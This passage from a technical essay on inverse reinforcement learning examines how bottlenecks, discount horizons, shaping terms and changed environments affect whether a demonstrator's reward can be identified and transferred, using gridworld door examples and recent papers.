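The formula for D is exact for every θ, so the effect is easy to calculate. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 1 again, but a reward of 0.1 per step on the right side, the information per step is still 0.48 at w = 0.5. It peaks at about 1.9 near w = 0.06, then falls to 0.17 at w = 0.01 and 0.001 at w = 0.001. The value at w = 0.01 is about 37 times lower than it was for θ near zero, when information was greatest at that w, although the spectral gap is 0.01 in both cases. The gap therefore doesn't determine how much an observer can learn about the reward, even when the layout, discount factor and entropy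 bonus are fixed.

This also limits the reversal as γ approaches 1. The log-odds of choosing the right side then approach θ/(λw). As the door narrows with θ fixed, the expert almost always chooses the same side, and the information about θ tends to zero. The reversal therefore holds only while θ is small compared with λw.

The observer can tell which side the expert prefers, but not how strongly. With θ = 0.1 and w = 0.01, the expert chooses right about 145 times for each time it chooses left. With θ = 0.2, the ratio is about 21,000 to 1. In either case, an observer who watches 50 choices will probably see the expert choose right every time. The observer can then rule out a tiny θ, but can't tell 0.1 from 0.2.

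A bottleneck can therefore make a reward hard to estimate, but through a different mechanism from the hypothesized one. It turns a moderate difference in reward into a large difference in value, which makes the expert's choices too predictable to show how large the difference in reward is. Raising λ from 1 to 5 would make the choices more random and increase the information at θ = 0.1 and w = 0.01 from 0.17 to 0.20, even though each choice would be less sensitive to the reward. Adding much more randomness would not help, because the information falls as 1/λ² when λ is very large.

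*Human irrationality* (2021) compared a perfectly rational person with people who deviate from rationality in systematic ways. It found that an irrational person can reveal more about the reward if the observer models the irrationality correctly. Some deviations increase the mutual information between the policy and the reward, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. But treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial beliefs about the reward.

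In the door example, behaviour determines only the ratio θ/λ, so an observer who assumes twice the true λ infers twice the true θ. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a similar mistake in gridworlds, using four levels of rationality from random to optimal. It trained its method on each type of expert under all four assumptions, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. With few demonstrations, the method worked better when it assumed that the expert was less deterministic than it was. A plausible reason is that the method then infers less from each observed action, which limits the damage when a small sample is unrepresentative.

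### Short horizons

An expert that doesn't look far ahead has little reason to care which side of a door it is on. The door formula, with θ near zero and λ = 1, gives this information per step:

| Probability w of being at the door | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 2.06 | 2.45 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 6.19 | 20.7 | 25 |
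| 0.001 | 0.020 | 2.03 | 62.4 | 250 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.24 | 20.6 | 2,500 |

With γ = 0.9, narrowing the door from w = 0.1 to w = 0.001 makes θ about 28 times harder to estimate. With γ = 0.999, which gives a longer horizon, the same change makes it about 25 times easier. An experiment that used only one of these horizons would appear to confirm or refute the hypothesis depending on which one it used.

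A deadline has a similar effect. Suppose w = 0.01 and the expert doesn't discount but knows that each episode ends after a fixed number of steps. Ten episodes of ten steps contain a total information of 6.7, while a single episode of 100 steps contains 418. The amount of data is the same, but an expert with at most nine steps left has little to gain by changing sides. Cutting a long demonstration into short pieces afterward doesn't lose this information, because the expert was still planning for the longer episode when it made its choices.

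The horizon that the observer assumes is another matter. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the learning algorithm uses a discount factor γ̂ below the expert's true factor γ₀. They bound the resulting loss in value by the sum of two terms. The first describes errors in the estimated reward:

(2R/(1 − γ̂)²) × √( log(|S| |Π|/(2δ)) / (2N) ).

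R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of observed state-action pairs, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at the discount factor γ̂. The second term, R(γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)), describes the loss from planning with too short a horizon. Raising γ̂ increases the first term and reduces the second.

The first term grows partly because a longer horizon makes more policies possible. Under the paper's assumptions about the rewards, only one policy is possible at γ̂ = 0, and the set of possible policies can only grow as γ̂ rises. Near γ̂ = 1 it contains at least |S|(|A| − 1)^(|S|−1) policies. A learner with little data can therefore overfit by choosing a reward that explains the observed actions but predicts unobserved ones badly.

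The experiments used two gridworlds, with 100 and 225 cells, and two "objectworlds", where the reward depends on nearby objects. The true discount factor was always 0.99. Xu and colleagues tested two standard algorithms and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. The best discount factor for learning was below 0.99 in all four tasks and for every amount of data. As the data increased, this best value fell sharply and then gradually rose. Choosing the discount factor by holding back a fifth of the data as a test set worked almost as well as choosing it with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

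These results support the general claim about overfitting more than the exact bound. With 100 cells, 100 observations, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ̂ = 0.9, the bound is about 127 even if only one policy is possible, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 100. The derivation also treats the observed states as a uniform sample, so it does not account for the poor coverage that a rarely used door can cause.

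The results also do not conflict with the door calculation, in which the expert's choices reveal more about the reward as its own horizon grows. Xu and colleagues keep the expert fixed and change the learner's horizon. Their expert is deterministic, and they score the learned policy by how often it agrees with the expert in the original environment. A shorter assumed horizon can improve that score without making the estimated reward more accurate.

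## Why can a learned reward fail when the environment changes?

If a learned reward is allowed to depend on actions, it can contain a shaping term that cancels out in the old environment but not in the new one. Making the reward depend only on states usually rules this out, but small errors in the reward can still add up to large errors in value when an agent plans with it. Bottlenecks matter in both cases, though not in the way the hypothesis predicts.

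### A bonus left at the old door

In the earlier example of two rooms of five by five cells, suppose the goal corner in the right-hand room gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Let f equal c in the right-hand room and 0 in the left-hand room. Shaping with f adds (1 − γ)c to every step that stays in the right-hand room, −γc to a step through the door from left to right, and c to a step from right to left. The demonstrator's behaviour fits every value of c equally well.

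Suppose γ = 0.99, the learned reward happens to have c = 1, and a builder moves the door along the wall. In the cell to the right of the old doorway, the action "left" still earns its bonus of 1, but the agent now stays where it is.

| Behaviour in the new environment | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| staying in the goal corner | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| pushing left at the old doorway, from the right-hand room | 1 | 0 |
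| pushing right at the old doorway, from the left-hand room | −0.99 | 0 |
| staying anywhere else in the right-hand room | 0.01 | 0 |

Unless λ is large, an agent that starts on the left walks through the new door, goes back to the old doorway and pushes against the wall forever. This earns no true reward, but its value under the learned reward is about 100, compared with 51 for the goal corner.

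If we ignore the time spent walking, pushing from the right is worth more than the goal whenever c is above 0.505, and pushing from the left is worth more whenever c is below −0.5. Shaping with c = 1 changes the value of each cell by at most 1, which is 2% of the goal corner's value of 50. An error this small is enough to make pushing worth more than the goal because the agent can collect it again at every step.

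The same calculation works for any f and any change in the transition law. Writing E_old and E_new for averages over the next state before and after the change,

f(s) − γE_old[f(s′)] = ( f(s) − γE_new[f(s′)] ) + γ( E_new[f(s′)] − E_old[f(s′)] ).

The first bracket is a shaping term in the new environment, so it does no harm. The rest is zero except where the change altered the outcome of an action. Moving the door alters the outcomes of four of the 200 state-action pairs, two at each doorway. Although there are 50 numbers the observer does not know, only the difference in f across the old doorway and the difference across the new one matter here.

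Most of the damage comes from the old doorway. If the observer forbids the agent to push against the wall there, the agent can gain from the error only by crossing at the new door, where it receives 0.99c too much on the way in and loses the same amount if it goes back. The agent then walks to the goal as it should for every c above about −50, including c = 1.

None of this depends on how narrow the door is. If the rooms were open to each other along the whole wall and the builder closed one of the five openings, pushing there would still give a reward of c at every step, and c would still be completely undetermined. A bottleneck does concentrate the shaping term in fewer steps. With one door, the squares of the term add up to 1.99c² over all state-action pairs, nearly all of it from the two steps through the door. With five openings, the total is 9.9c². Changing the value of one cell in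 the middle of a room by c takes 7.9c², so with one door it takes a smaller change in the reward to shift the value of the entire right-hand room than to shift that of a single cell. This is why the corresponding singular value is small. A penalty on large rewards would do little to suppress such a term.

### Small errors that add up

If the reward depends only on the state, the remaining problem is estimation error. In the earlier single-door model, w is the probability of being at the door and θ is the extra reward per step on the right. The difference in value between the two sides is θ/(1 − γ + γw).

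Suppose the observer overestimates θ by δ and an agent plans in a target environment where it meets the door with probability w′. Its error in the value difference is then

δ / (1 − γ + γw′).

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, this is 0.002 for w′ = 0.5 and 0.09 for w′ = 0.001. The source environment affects δ, but only the target environment affects how much δ grows.

The table combines the two effects. It assumes 100,000 observed steps, γ = 0.99, λ = 1 and θ close to zero. The errors are standard errors, and the loss is the expected total discounted reward, including the entropy bonus, that the new agent gives up.

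| w in the source | w′ in the target | Error in θ | Error in value difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0046 | 0.009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0046 | 0.23 | 0.0064 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0046 | 0.42 | 0.0021 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.003 | 0.00004 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.064 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0022 | 0.11 | 0.0015 |

The loss is largest when the expert demonstrates in an open environment and the new agent works in one with a narrow door. It is smallest in the reverse case. The hypothesis, however, predicted larger losses when the expert's environment has the bottleneck, because the bottleneck was supposed to make the reward hard to infer from the demonstrations.

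The loss is larger at w′ = 0.01 than at w′ = 0.001, even though the value error is smaller, because the agent makes ten times as many choices at the door. For small errors the loss is

λ × (information per step in the target) × δ² / ( 2(1 − γ) ).

This information also determines how fast an observer could learn θ by watching an expert in the target. So mistakes about the reward cause the most loss in environments where an expert's behaviour would reveal the most about it. Villin and colleagues prove a general version for rewards with many features. Once there is enough data, the loss in a target is at most a confidence term multiplied by the largest ratio, over all directions, of the target's information to the information already gathered. The confidence term doesn't depend on the target.

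All the losses in the table are small. An error between 0 and δ per step changes any policy's total reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), so an agent trained on the learned reward can't lose more than that, which is 0.46 for δ = 0.0046. More demonstrations make δ smaller, but in the moved-door example the observer learns nothing about c from them.

Amplification can do serious harm only if δ is comparable to the reward differences that matter in the target. This can happen when a bottleneck makes the expert too predictable. For example, with w = 0.01, 50 choices hardly distinguish θ = 0.1 from θ = 0.2. Suppose the agent's reward is then reduced by 0.15 for each step it spends on the right. If θ is 0.1, the agent should mostly stay on the left, but an agent trained with θ = 0.2 mostly stays on the right and loses about 0.04 per step. The source bottleneck contributes to this failure, but not because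 P − I is nearly singular.

### Bounds for any environment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have general bounds for rewards that may depend on actions. They assume that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency, for example because episodes start in random cells. They measure the distance d between two rewards modulo shaping. To compute it, take the difference between the rewards, subtract whichever shaping term leaves the smallest remainder, and take the square root of the sum of the remainder's squares. If an agent optimises reward r and someone scores it by reward r′, its loss satisfies

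(σ/2) d² ≤ loss ≤ d² / (2η).

The positive constants σ and η depend on the environment and on the entropy bonus.

The lower bound is useful in the source, where the expert optimises the true reward. If the expert also does nearly as well as possible by the learned reward, the two rewards must be close modulo shaping. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) also uses the expert's shortfall under a reward, but without the entropy bonus, to grade how well that reward fits the behaviour instead of only accepting or rejecting it. The upper bound is useful in the target, but there the distance d is taken modulo the target's shaping terms, which differ from the source's. In the moved-door example with c = 1, the distance between the learned and the true reward is zero in the source and about 1.4 in the target.

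Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the two sets of shaping terms using principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. Each set is a subspace with as many dimensions as there are states. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between two such vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on, giving one angle per dimension. For any two transition laws, the first angle is zero because constant rewards are shaping terms in every environment. If the largest angle is also zero, the environments have the same shaping terms.

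Their theorem on local changes concerns an observer who has watched one expert in one environment. Let θ_max be the largest principal angle between the source and the target, let D be the greatest distance between any two rewards the observer considers possible, and suppose the expert falls short of the optimum by at most ε̂ under the learned reward. Then the loss in the target is at most the larger of

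4ε̂ / (ησ) and 2D² sin²(θ_max) / η.

More data reduces only the first of these. The second is the price of having seen a single environment, and it vanishes as the target approaches the source. (With two experts in sufficiently different environments, a similar bound covers every target.)

A change that looks local on a floor plan may not be local in this sense. Moving the door changes only 2% of the state-action pairs, but the largest principal angle is close to 90 degrees because the room function's shaping term is almost perpendicular to every shaping term of the new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also bound the sine of this angle by γ/(1 − γ) × √(|S|/|A|) times the largest singular value of the difference between the transition laws. For the moved door, the bound is 700, which is uninformative because a sine can't exceed 1.

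When γ is close to 1, moves always succeed and the agent can undo each of them, the bottleneck's effect on the angle can be calculated as an electrical resistance. Suppose a one-ohm resistor connects every pair of neighbouring cells, and the change blocks the passage between two neighbouring cells. Then sin²(θ_max) is the resistance between those two cells before the change. In the middle of a large open grid this is half an ohm, so the angle is 45 degrees. At the only door between two rooms it is one ohm, because the current has no other path, so the angle is 90 degrees. A bottleneck therefore makes the bound on the loss about twice as large. The bound is smaller in an open room because f can't jump across one step without also changing across neighbouring steps, which uses up part of the allowance D.

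The constants are a weakness of these results. For the usual entropy bonus, the factor 1/(ησ) that multiplies ε̂ grows exponentially with the effective horizon. With four actions, γ = 0.99, λ = 1 and rewards up to 0.5, it exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. The exponential growth comes from σ, which must be small enough to cover experts that almost never take some of their actions. A bonus based on the Tsallis entropy keeps such actions more common and reduces the growth to the fifth power of the horizon. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their conditions as sufficient for the worst case and leave open whether the constants can be improved. The bounds also don't use restrictions such as a state-only reward, which would rule out the room function's shaping term.

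### One source, one target

A practitioner usually has demonstrations from one environment and must act in another. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the observer knows the average reward in each state under some fixed "anchor" policy, rather than trying to resolve the ambiguity in the reward. Economists often make such an assumption, for example that a firm earns nothing while it is out of the market. This assumption selects exactly one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, and the guarantees apply to that reward.

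If the anchor is wrong, the guarantees don't apply to the true reward. For example, the goal might be in the top right-hand corner, and the anchor might be that moving up earns nothing in any cell. This is false in the goal corner, where pushing up against the wall earns 0.5 per step. The assumption shifts the goal's reward to the moves that enter its column, so the learned reward for stepping into the goal from the side is 49.5. This learned reward produces the right policy in the original environment. But if a thin wall later appears beside the goal, the agent can push against it and collect 49.5 at every step.

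Small errors in the estimated policy can produce a misplaced shaping term even when the anchor is correct. Suppose the observer knows the true reward for moving up in every cell, but overestimates by 1% how often the expert moves up in the right-hand room. With λ = 1, the log-probability is then off by 0.01. To keep the reward for "up" at its known value, the method has to lower the value function by 0.01 at each step of an agent that always moves up. That agent never leaves the room, so the errors add up to 0.01/(1 − γ) = 1. The learned reward then contains the room function with c = −1, and after the door moves, the agent pushes against the old doorway from the left.

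Here the learned reward does get worse when the source chain under the anchor policy mixes slowly. The expert's own chain has no effect. If the anchor policy chooses uniformly among the four moves, the source chain is the random walk, which amplifies the slowest error pattern more on larger grids. The formula for the leading errors in Hao and colleagues includes this amplification as the inverse of I − γP for the source under the anchor policy. It also includes the corresponding inverse for the target under the target's best policy, which is the amplification described earlier.

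The paper compares a modular method, which estimates the reward first and then plans with it, with a coupled method, which solves the equations for the source and target environments together. If the reward estimate doesn't satisfy the source equation exactly, the modular method carries the discrepancy into the target, while the coupled method cancels its leading effect. Neither method removes errors from misjudging the transitions in the source.

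Both methods need data covering the states and actions that the target's best policy uses. Their bounds contain the largest ratio between how often that policy takes an action in some state and how often the data contain that action and state. For the coupled method, this includes the source data. If the policy takes some action in a cell beside the new door 1% of the time, but that action and cell make up only 0.01% of the demonstrations, the ratio is at least 100. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement by pooling demonstrations from several agents with different but related rewards, so only some of them need to visit each state. Even with good coverage, the bound on the loss in Hao and colleagues shrinks slowly, with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

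Hao and colleagues tested the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments. The target differed from the source in its dynamics, discount factor and entropy bonus. With 2,500 source episodes and the weakest entropy bonus, the coupled method cut the mean squared error in the target's values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. A third method, which corrected the modular solution afterwards, also had a loss of 0.168, although its squared error in the reward was more than three times that of the modular method. So large errors in values or rewards needn't cause much loss if they hardly change which action looks best. The test was also mild because, unlike moving a door, the change in dynamics didn't alter which transitions were possible.

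### Choosing a reward cautiously

An observer who can't find an anchor might look for a policy that does reasonably well under all the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose minimising the worst loss over these rewards. They call the smallest achievable worst loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for a given task, such as planning in a new environment. The same demonstrations can be informative for one task and uninformative for another. If the task is to output a reward instead of a policy, the reward with the smallest worst loss may not fit the behaviour itself, because it lies in the middle of the rewards that do.

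In the moved-door example, suppose the observer knows everything about the reward except c, the amount of shaping relative to the true reward, and knows that c lies between −1 and 1. Going to the goal then loses at most 0.5 per step, while pushing at the old doorway from the right could lose 1.99. The cautious choice is therefore to go to the goal, which is also the correct choice.

This works because the range is centred on the true reward, but the observer can't know where the centre is. If the range runs from 0 to 2 instead, going to the goal could lose 1.48 per step, while pushing from the right could lose at most 0.5. The most cautious agent then chooses at random at the start and pushes against the wall with probability 0.75. Both ranges contain the true reward, and the demonstrations give no reason to prefer either.

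The rewards must be bounded, because otherwise the worst loss is infinite. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that a common bound, which limits every reward to between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others before the observer has seen any data. Its method removes this bias by bounding the value function and the advantages instead, and then plans with the average of all the rewards that fit. For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, this average is log π(a | s), up to scale. This is the reward with v = 0 that amounts to behavioural cloning, so an agent that plans with it copies the expert's actions at the old door.

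The paper's simulations show the same tendency. An expert moves around a 10 × 10 grid, and in the new environment each arrow action moves the agent in the opposite direction. The agent trained on the average reward tries to repeat the expert's actions in each cell. This is right if the expert's reward depended on which action it took but wrong if it depended on where it went, and we can't tell which from the demonstrations.

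The worst-case approach also faces a computational obstacle, because finding the policy with the smallest worst-case loss in a new environment is hard in general. Lazzati and Metelli prove guarantees for an algorithm that only estimates how much better one given policy is than another. Lazzati and colleagues show that in large state spaces, an observer can't even efficiently learn the set of rewards that fit the observed behavior without further assumptions.

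### Changes with predictable effects

For some changes to the environment, all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour make the same predictions. Economists have closely studied when this happens. They infer firms' costs and profits from decisions such as when to enter a market, then predict how the firms would respond to a new policy. Their standard model has the same mathematical form as the soft-optimal expert and leaves the reward ambiguous in the same way. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, checkable from transition data, for a change to have predictable effects.

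Adding a known amount to the reward meets the condition, because the transitions haven't changed and so the unknown part of the reward is still a shaping term. Removing an action also meets it, because the shaping terms for the remaining actions still cancel out. Multiplying the reward for only some actions by a known factor generally doesn't, because it also multiplies the unknown shaping terms for those actions and leaves the rest unchanged.

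A learned reward also generally fails when the transition law changes. Let T_a be the transition matrix for action a. If only the transitions change, the condition requires the matrix (I − γT_a)(I − γT_b)⁻¹ to stay the same for every pair of actions a and b. This means the two environments have the same shaping terms, so the largest principal angle between their spaces of shaping terms is zero. A wheel of fortune meets the condition if its odds change but the agent still has no influence on the outcome. Like the condition for identifying a state-only reward, this one compares individual actions instead of averaging over them.

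The ambiguity has practical consequences in economics. To estimate firms' entry costs, researchers often assume that a firm recovers nothing when it leaves the market. If firms do recover something, the estimated entry costs are too low. The estimated model still fits the observed decisions perfectly, but Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that it can mispredict the effect of a subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs, and even get the direction wrong. Using data on American farmland, they also compared two models with different assumptions about the cost of switching between crops and other uses. The models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, which resembles a tax on fertiliser.

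Restricting the form of the reward can make some effects of a changed environment predictable. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most of the changes in transitions studied in the economic literature have predictable effects if the researchers' parametric assumptions are correct. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is a restriction of the same kind. An effect is predictable in this sense only if the expert's policy is known exactly. The penalty of 0.15 for being on the right side of the door is a known additive change to the reward, so its effect is predictable in principle, but an observer who has seen only 50 choices can't predict it.

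When the effects aren't predictable, it may still be possible to bound them. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) computes the full range of outcomes consistent with observed behaviour and mild assumptions, such as positive entry costs. The range can have far fewer dimensions when a change affects only a few states and actions, just as only two unknown numbers matter when a door moves. The paper applies the method to an earlier study of export subsidies, which had ranked subsidies for export revenue first and subsidies for entry costs last. That ranking still holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but only if the amount a firm recovers on leaving the export market is the same in every state. Without that assumption, subsidies for entry costs could be the best.

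## How much does a second environment help?

An observer can make a reward less ambiguous by watching the same demonstrator in another environment. Each environment leaves its own shaping terms undetermined, so a wrong reward fits both sets of demonstrations only if its error is a shaping term in both environments. Even when two floor plans look very different, an important error can be a shaping term in both.

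### The rank condition

Write the transition laws of the two environments as matrices T⁰ and T¹, with a row for every state and action and a column for every next state. Then T⁰f lists the expected next value of f for every state and action. Let E be the matrix that copies a function of the state to all actions, so that (Ef)(s, a) = f(s). The shaping terms of the first environment are the functions (E − γT⁰)f, and an error fits both experts if there are functions f and g with

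(E − γT⁰) f = (E − γT¹) g.

Constant functions always solve this equation. Cao and colleagues call the environments value-distinguishing if every solution contains at least one constant function, and prove that behaviour then identifies the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a condition that a computer can check, and proves that it is necessary as well as sufficient:

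rank [E − γT⁰, E − γT¹] = 2|S| − 1.

The brackets put the two matrices side by side, which gives 2|S| columns. The rank is always less than 2|S| because the constants make one column depend on the others.

Many pairs of environments satisfy the rank condition. The same paper tested randomly drawn transition laws with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 for all 100 random seeds. The condition also held for a 100-cell gridworld in which the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other.

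The rank, however, only determines whether the solution is unique. Cao and colleagues remarked that the stability of this system depends on its singular values. If the largest is many times the second smallest, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the inferred value functions. Errors in the transition laws cause a similar problem, since a tiny error can raise the rank of a matrix that should fail the rank test. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore gives a safety margin. If each action's estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the true environments are certain to pass when the second-smallest singular value of the estimated system exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. With four actions and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 2.8ε.

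### A wrong reward that fits both experts

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built an example in which the rank condition holds but gives almost no protection. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the agent starts in either state with equal probability. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other, this probability is 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β.

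With β = 0, both environments are wheels of fortune and reveal nothing. For every β above 0, the rank is 3, as the condition requires. The proof uses a 3 × 3 block of the matrix with determinant βγ(1 − γ), which is 0.09β here. This determinant is positive but approaches 0 as β does.

Suppose the observer infers a reward of −1 in state 1, the negative of the true reward. This explains the first expert perfectly. The second expert's only choice that matters is between the two actions in state 0. If β = 0.01, this expert takes action 1 there about 50.2% of the time, whereas the negated reward predicts 49.8%. The observer needs about 50,000 of these choices, or 200,000 steps, before the difference reaches two standard errors.

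In a third environment, an agent in state 0 can stay there or move to state 1, which it can then never leave. The expert would leave state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step. An agent trained on the negated reward stays there with probability 0.96, and loses 4.81 out of a best possible total of about 16.2, counting entropy bonuses. (The paper's formula for this environment seems to contain a misprint. As printed, it gives a loss of about 1.1, while the version described here gives the paper's figure of 4.81.)

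### The angle between two environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank with the second principal angle θ₂ between the two environments' sets of shaping terms. This angle is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. In the example, sin θ₂ shrinks at least in proportion to β.

Suppose that each expert falls short of the optimum by at most ε̂ under the learned reward. Then an agent trained on that reward loses at most

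ε̂ / ( ησ sin²(θ₂/2) )

in any environment whatsoever, where η and σ are the constants from their earlier bounds. The proof is geometric. Each expert's behaviour confines the error in the reward to a thin strip around the shaping terms of that expert's environment. If the two strips cross at a right angle, they overlap in a small square. If they cross at a narrow angle, they overlap in a long diamond, whose far corner lies 1/sin(θ₂/2) times as far from the centre as the edge of a strip. The loss grows with the square of that distance:

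| Second principal angle | Factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|
| 90° | 2 |
| 30° | 15 |
| 10° | 132 |
| 1° | 13,100 |

Replacing the columns of each half of the matrix with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same shaping terms makes its second-smallest singular value √2 sin(θ₂/2). This replacement matters in rooms because the original columns measure changes in value instead of changes in reward. For two rooms of 30 × 30 cells whose door moves between environments, the original matrix shrinks the room function to about 0.07 of its size. But its shaping terms in the two environments are more than 80 degrees apart, so an error of this kind is easy to detect from behaviour in the second environment. As with P − I, a small singular value may mean only that a small change in reward makes a large difference in value.

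The angle is a better guide than the bound's constants. For the usual entropy bonus, the loss is at most ε̂ times

2H²D |S| |A|^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ) / ( ν² λ sin²(θ₂/2) ),

where H is the effective horizon, R the largest possible reward, D the greatest distance between two candidate rewards, and ν the smallest share of (discounted) time that any policy spends in any state. Take two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1. Even if the environments are at right angles, the factor is about 2.5 × 10¹⁸. With the Tsallis entropy it is still 3.5 × 10¹². The number of demonstrations that the paper's algorithm needs grows as 1/ε̂², so nobody could collect enough for the guarantee to say anything useful about an actual task.

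### Changing the rooms or changing the door

If T⁰f = T¹f, the function f has the same shaping term in both environments, so watching both experts reveals nothing about f. For a room function, this equality holds whenever each action has the same chance of leading into each room in both environments. Slippery floors and moved furniture meet this condition, so watching the demonstrator before and after such changes does not reduce the ambiguity between the rooms.

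This is true however wide the door is. The Markov chain mixes faster if the two rooms are joined along their whole length, but the same ambiguity remains if every step between them works the same way in both environments.

The second environment therefore has to change the crossings, which moving the door does. In the two rooms of five by five cells, suppose the shaping terms of a function f before the move equal those of a function g after it. In a corner, pushing against the wall leaves the agent in place in both environments, so f − γf = g − γg and therefore f = g there. Moves that are the same in both environments extend this equality from cell to cell, so f = g throughout both rooms. At the old doorway, the action "right" used to lead through and now leaves the agent in place, so f must have equal values on the two sides. The same holds at the new doorway, and there are no other restrictions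 on f.

The move therefore rules out the room function, which has unequal values on the two sides of a doorway. But it removes only two of the 50 dimensions of ambiguity, and the rank is 52 instead of the required 99. In general, the rank condition can hold only if T⁰ − T¹ has rank |S| − 1, so the environments have to differ almost everywhere. Here they differ in only four of the 200 state-action pairs.

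For many purposes, two dimensions are enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that every reward that fits two experts gives the right policy in a third environment if and only if watching a third expert there would not narrow down the reward further. The two door positions meet this condition for a floor plan with both doors open, or with both closed, although 48 dimensions remain undetermined.

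A door in a third position does not meet this condition, because the observer never learned the difference in f across that part of the wall. The agent may therefore get too much or too little reward for walking through the door. This does far less harm than a bonus at an old doorway, because the agent can't collect the extra reward at every step. If the observer has seen the door in all five possible positions, the reward transfers exactly to any arrangement of doors in that wall.

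Changing the door's success rate helps less than moving the door. Suppose an attempt to go through succeeds with probability 0.9 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, and that f is c in the right-hand room and 0 in the left-hand one. Raising c by an eighth in the second environment makes up for the lower success rate. The two shaping terms then differ by 0.00125c in each step that starts in the right-hand room (with γ = 0.99), and the angle between them is about 0.4 degrees. By the strip argument, that would multiply the bound by about 85,000. But the angle overstates the difficulty, because an agent that stays in the right-hand room receives the small difference at every step. The total is 0.125c, and an expert that is undecided between the rooms would respond to it.

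Some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments are added. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers exogenous variables, such as the weather, which change independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state. If an agent likes sunshine but can't affect the weather, its behaviour won't reveal that preference in any environment. Any reward that depends only on the weather is a shaping term in every such environment, even if the weather follows different laws in each.

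For the same reason, the error is harmless as long as the weather stays beyond the agent's control. The paper tested this in a gridworld with 100 cells and four wind directions, or 400 states, where a random wind blows the agent one cell further at each step. After the observer had seen four experts under different wind distributions, further experts revealed nothing more. The reward was still not fully identified, but it gave the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced. The paper conjectures that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions.

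A second test used a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity drifts randomly. With two experts, the rank was 552, below the required 799, but the reward still transferred exactly to a third environment with much more volatile productivity. When the observer also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, two experts determined the weights exactly.

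### The same rooms with another horizon

The observer can also leave the environment alone and watch two experts who share a reward but discount the future differently. Let their discount factors be γ₁ and γ₂, and let T_a be the transition matrix for action a. An error fits both if

f − γ₁T_a f = g − γ₂T_a g for every action a.

Subtracting the equation for one action from the equation for another shows that γ₁f − γ₂g has the same expected next value under every action. If only constants have this property, then γ₁f − γ₂g is constant. Substituting this into the equation shows that f − g is constant too. Since γ₁ ≠ γ₂, f and g must both be constant.

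So two discount factors identify a reward that may depend on actions whenever one expert would identify a state-only reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this condition is also necessary. The cell-to-cell argument along the walls showed that the two rooms meet it. A patient and an impatient expert in the same rooms therefore determine the whole reward up to a constant, including the difference between the rooms, even though the door never moves. The paper also recovers the reward of a 100-cell gridworld, which meets the condition, by changing only the discount factor.

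How different do the discount factors have to be? Suppose the learned reward fits an expert with γ₁ = 0.99 exactly but contains the room function with height c. For an expert with discount factor γ₂, the error makes entering the right-hand room for good less attractive, compared with staying on the left for good, by

c (γ₁ − γ₂) / (1 − γ₂).

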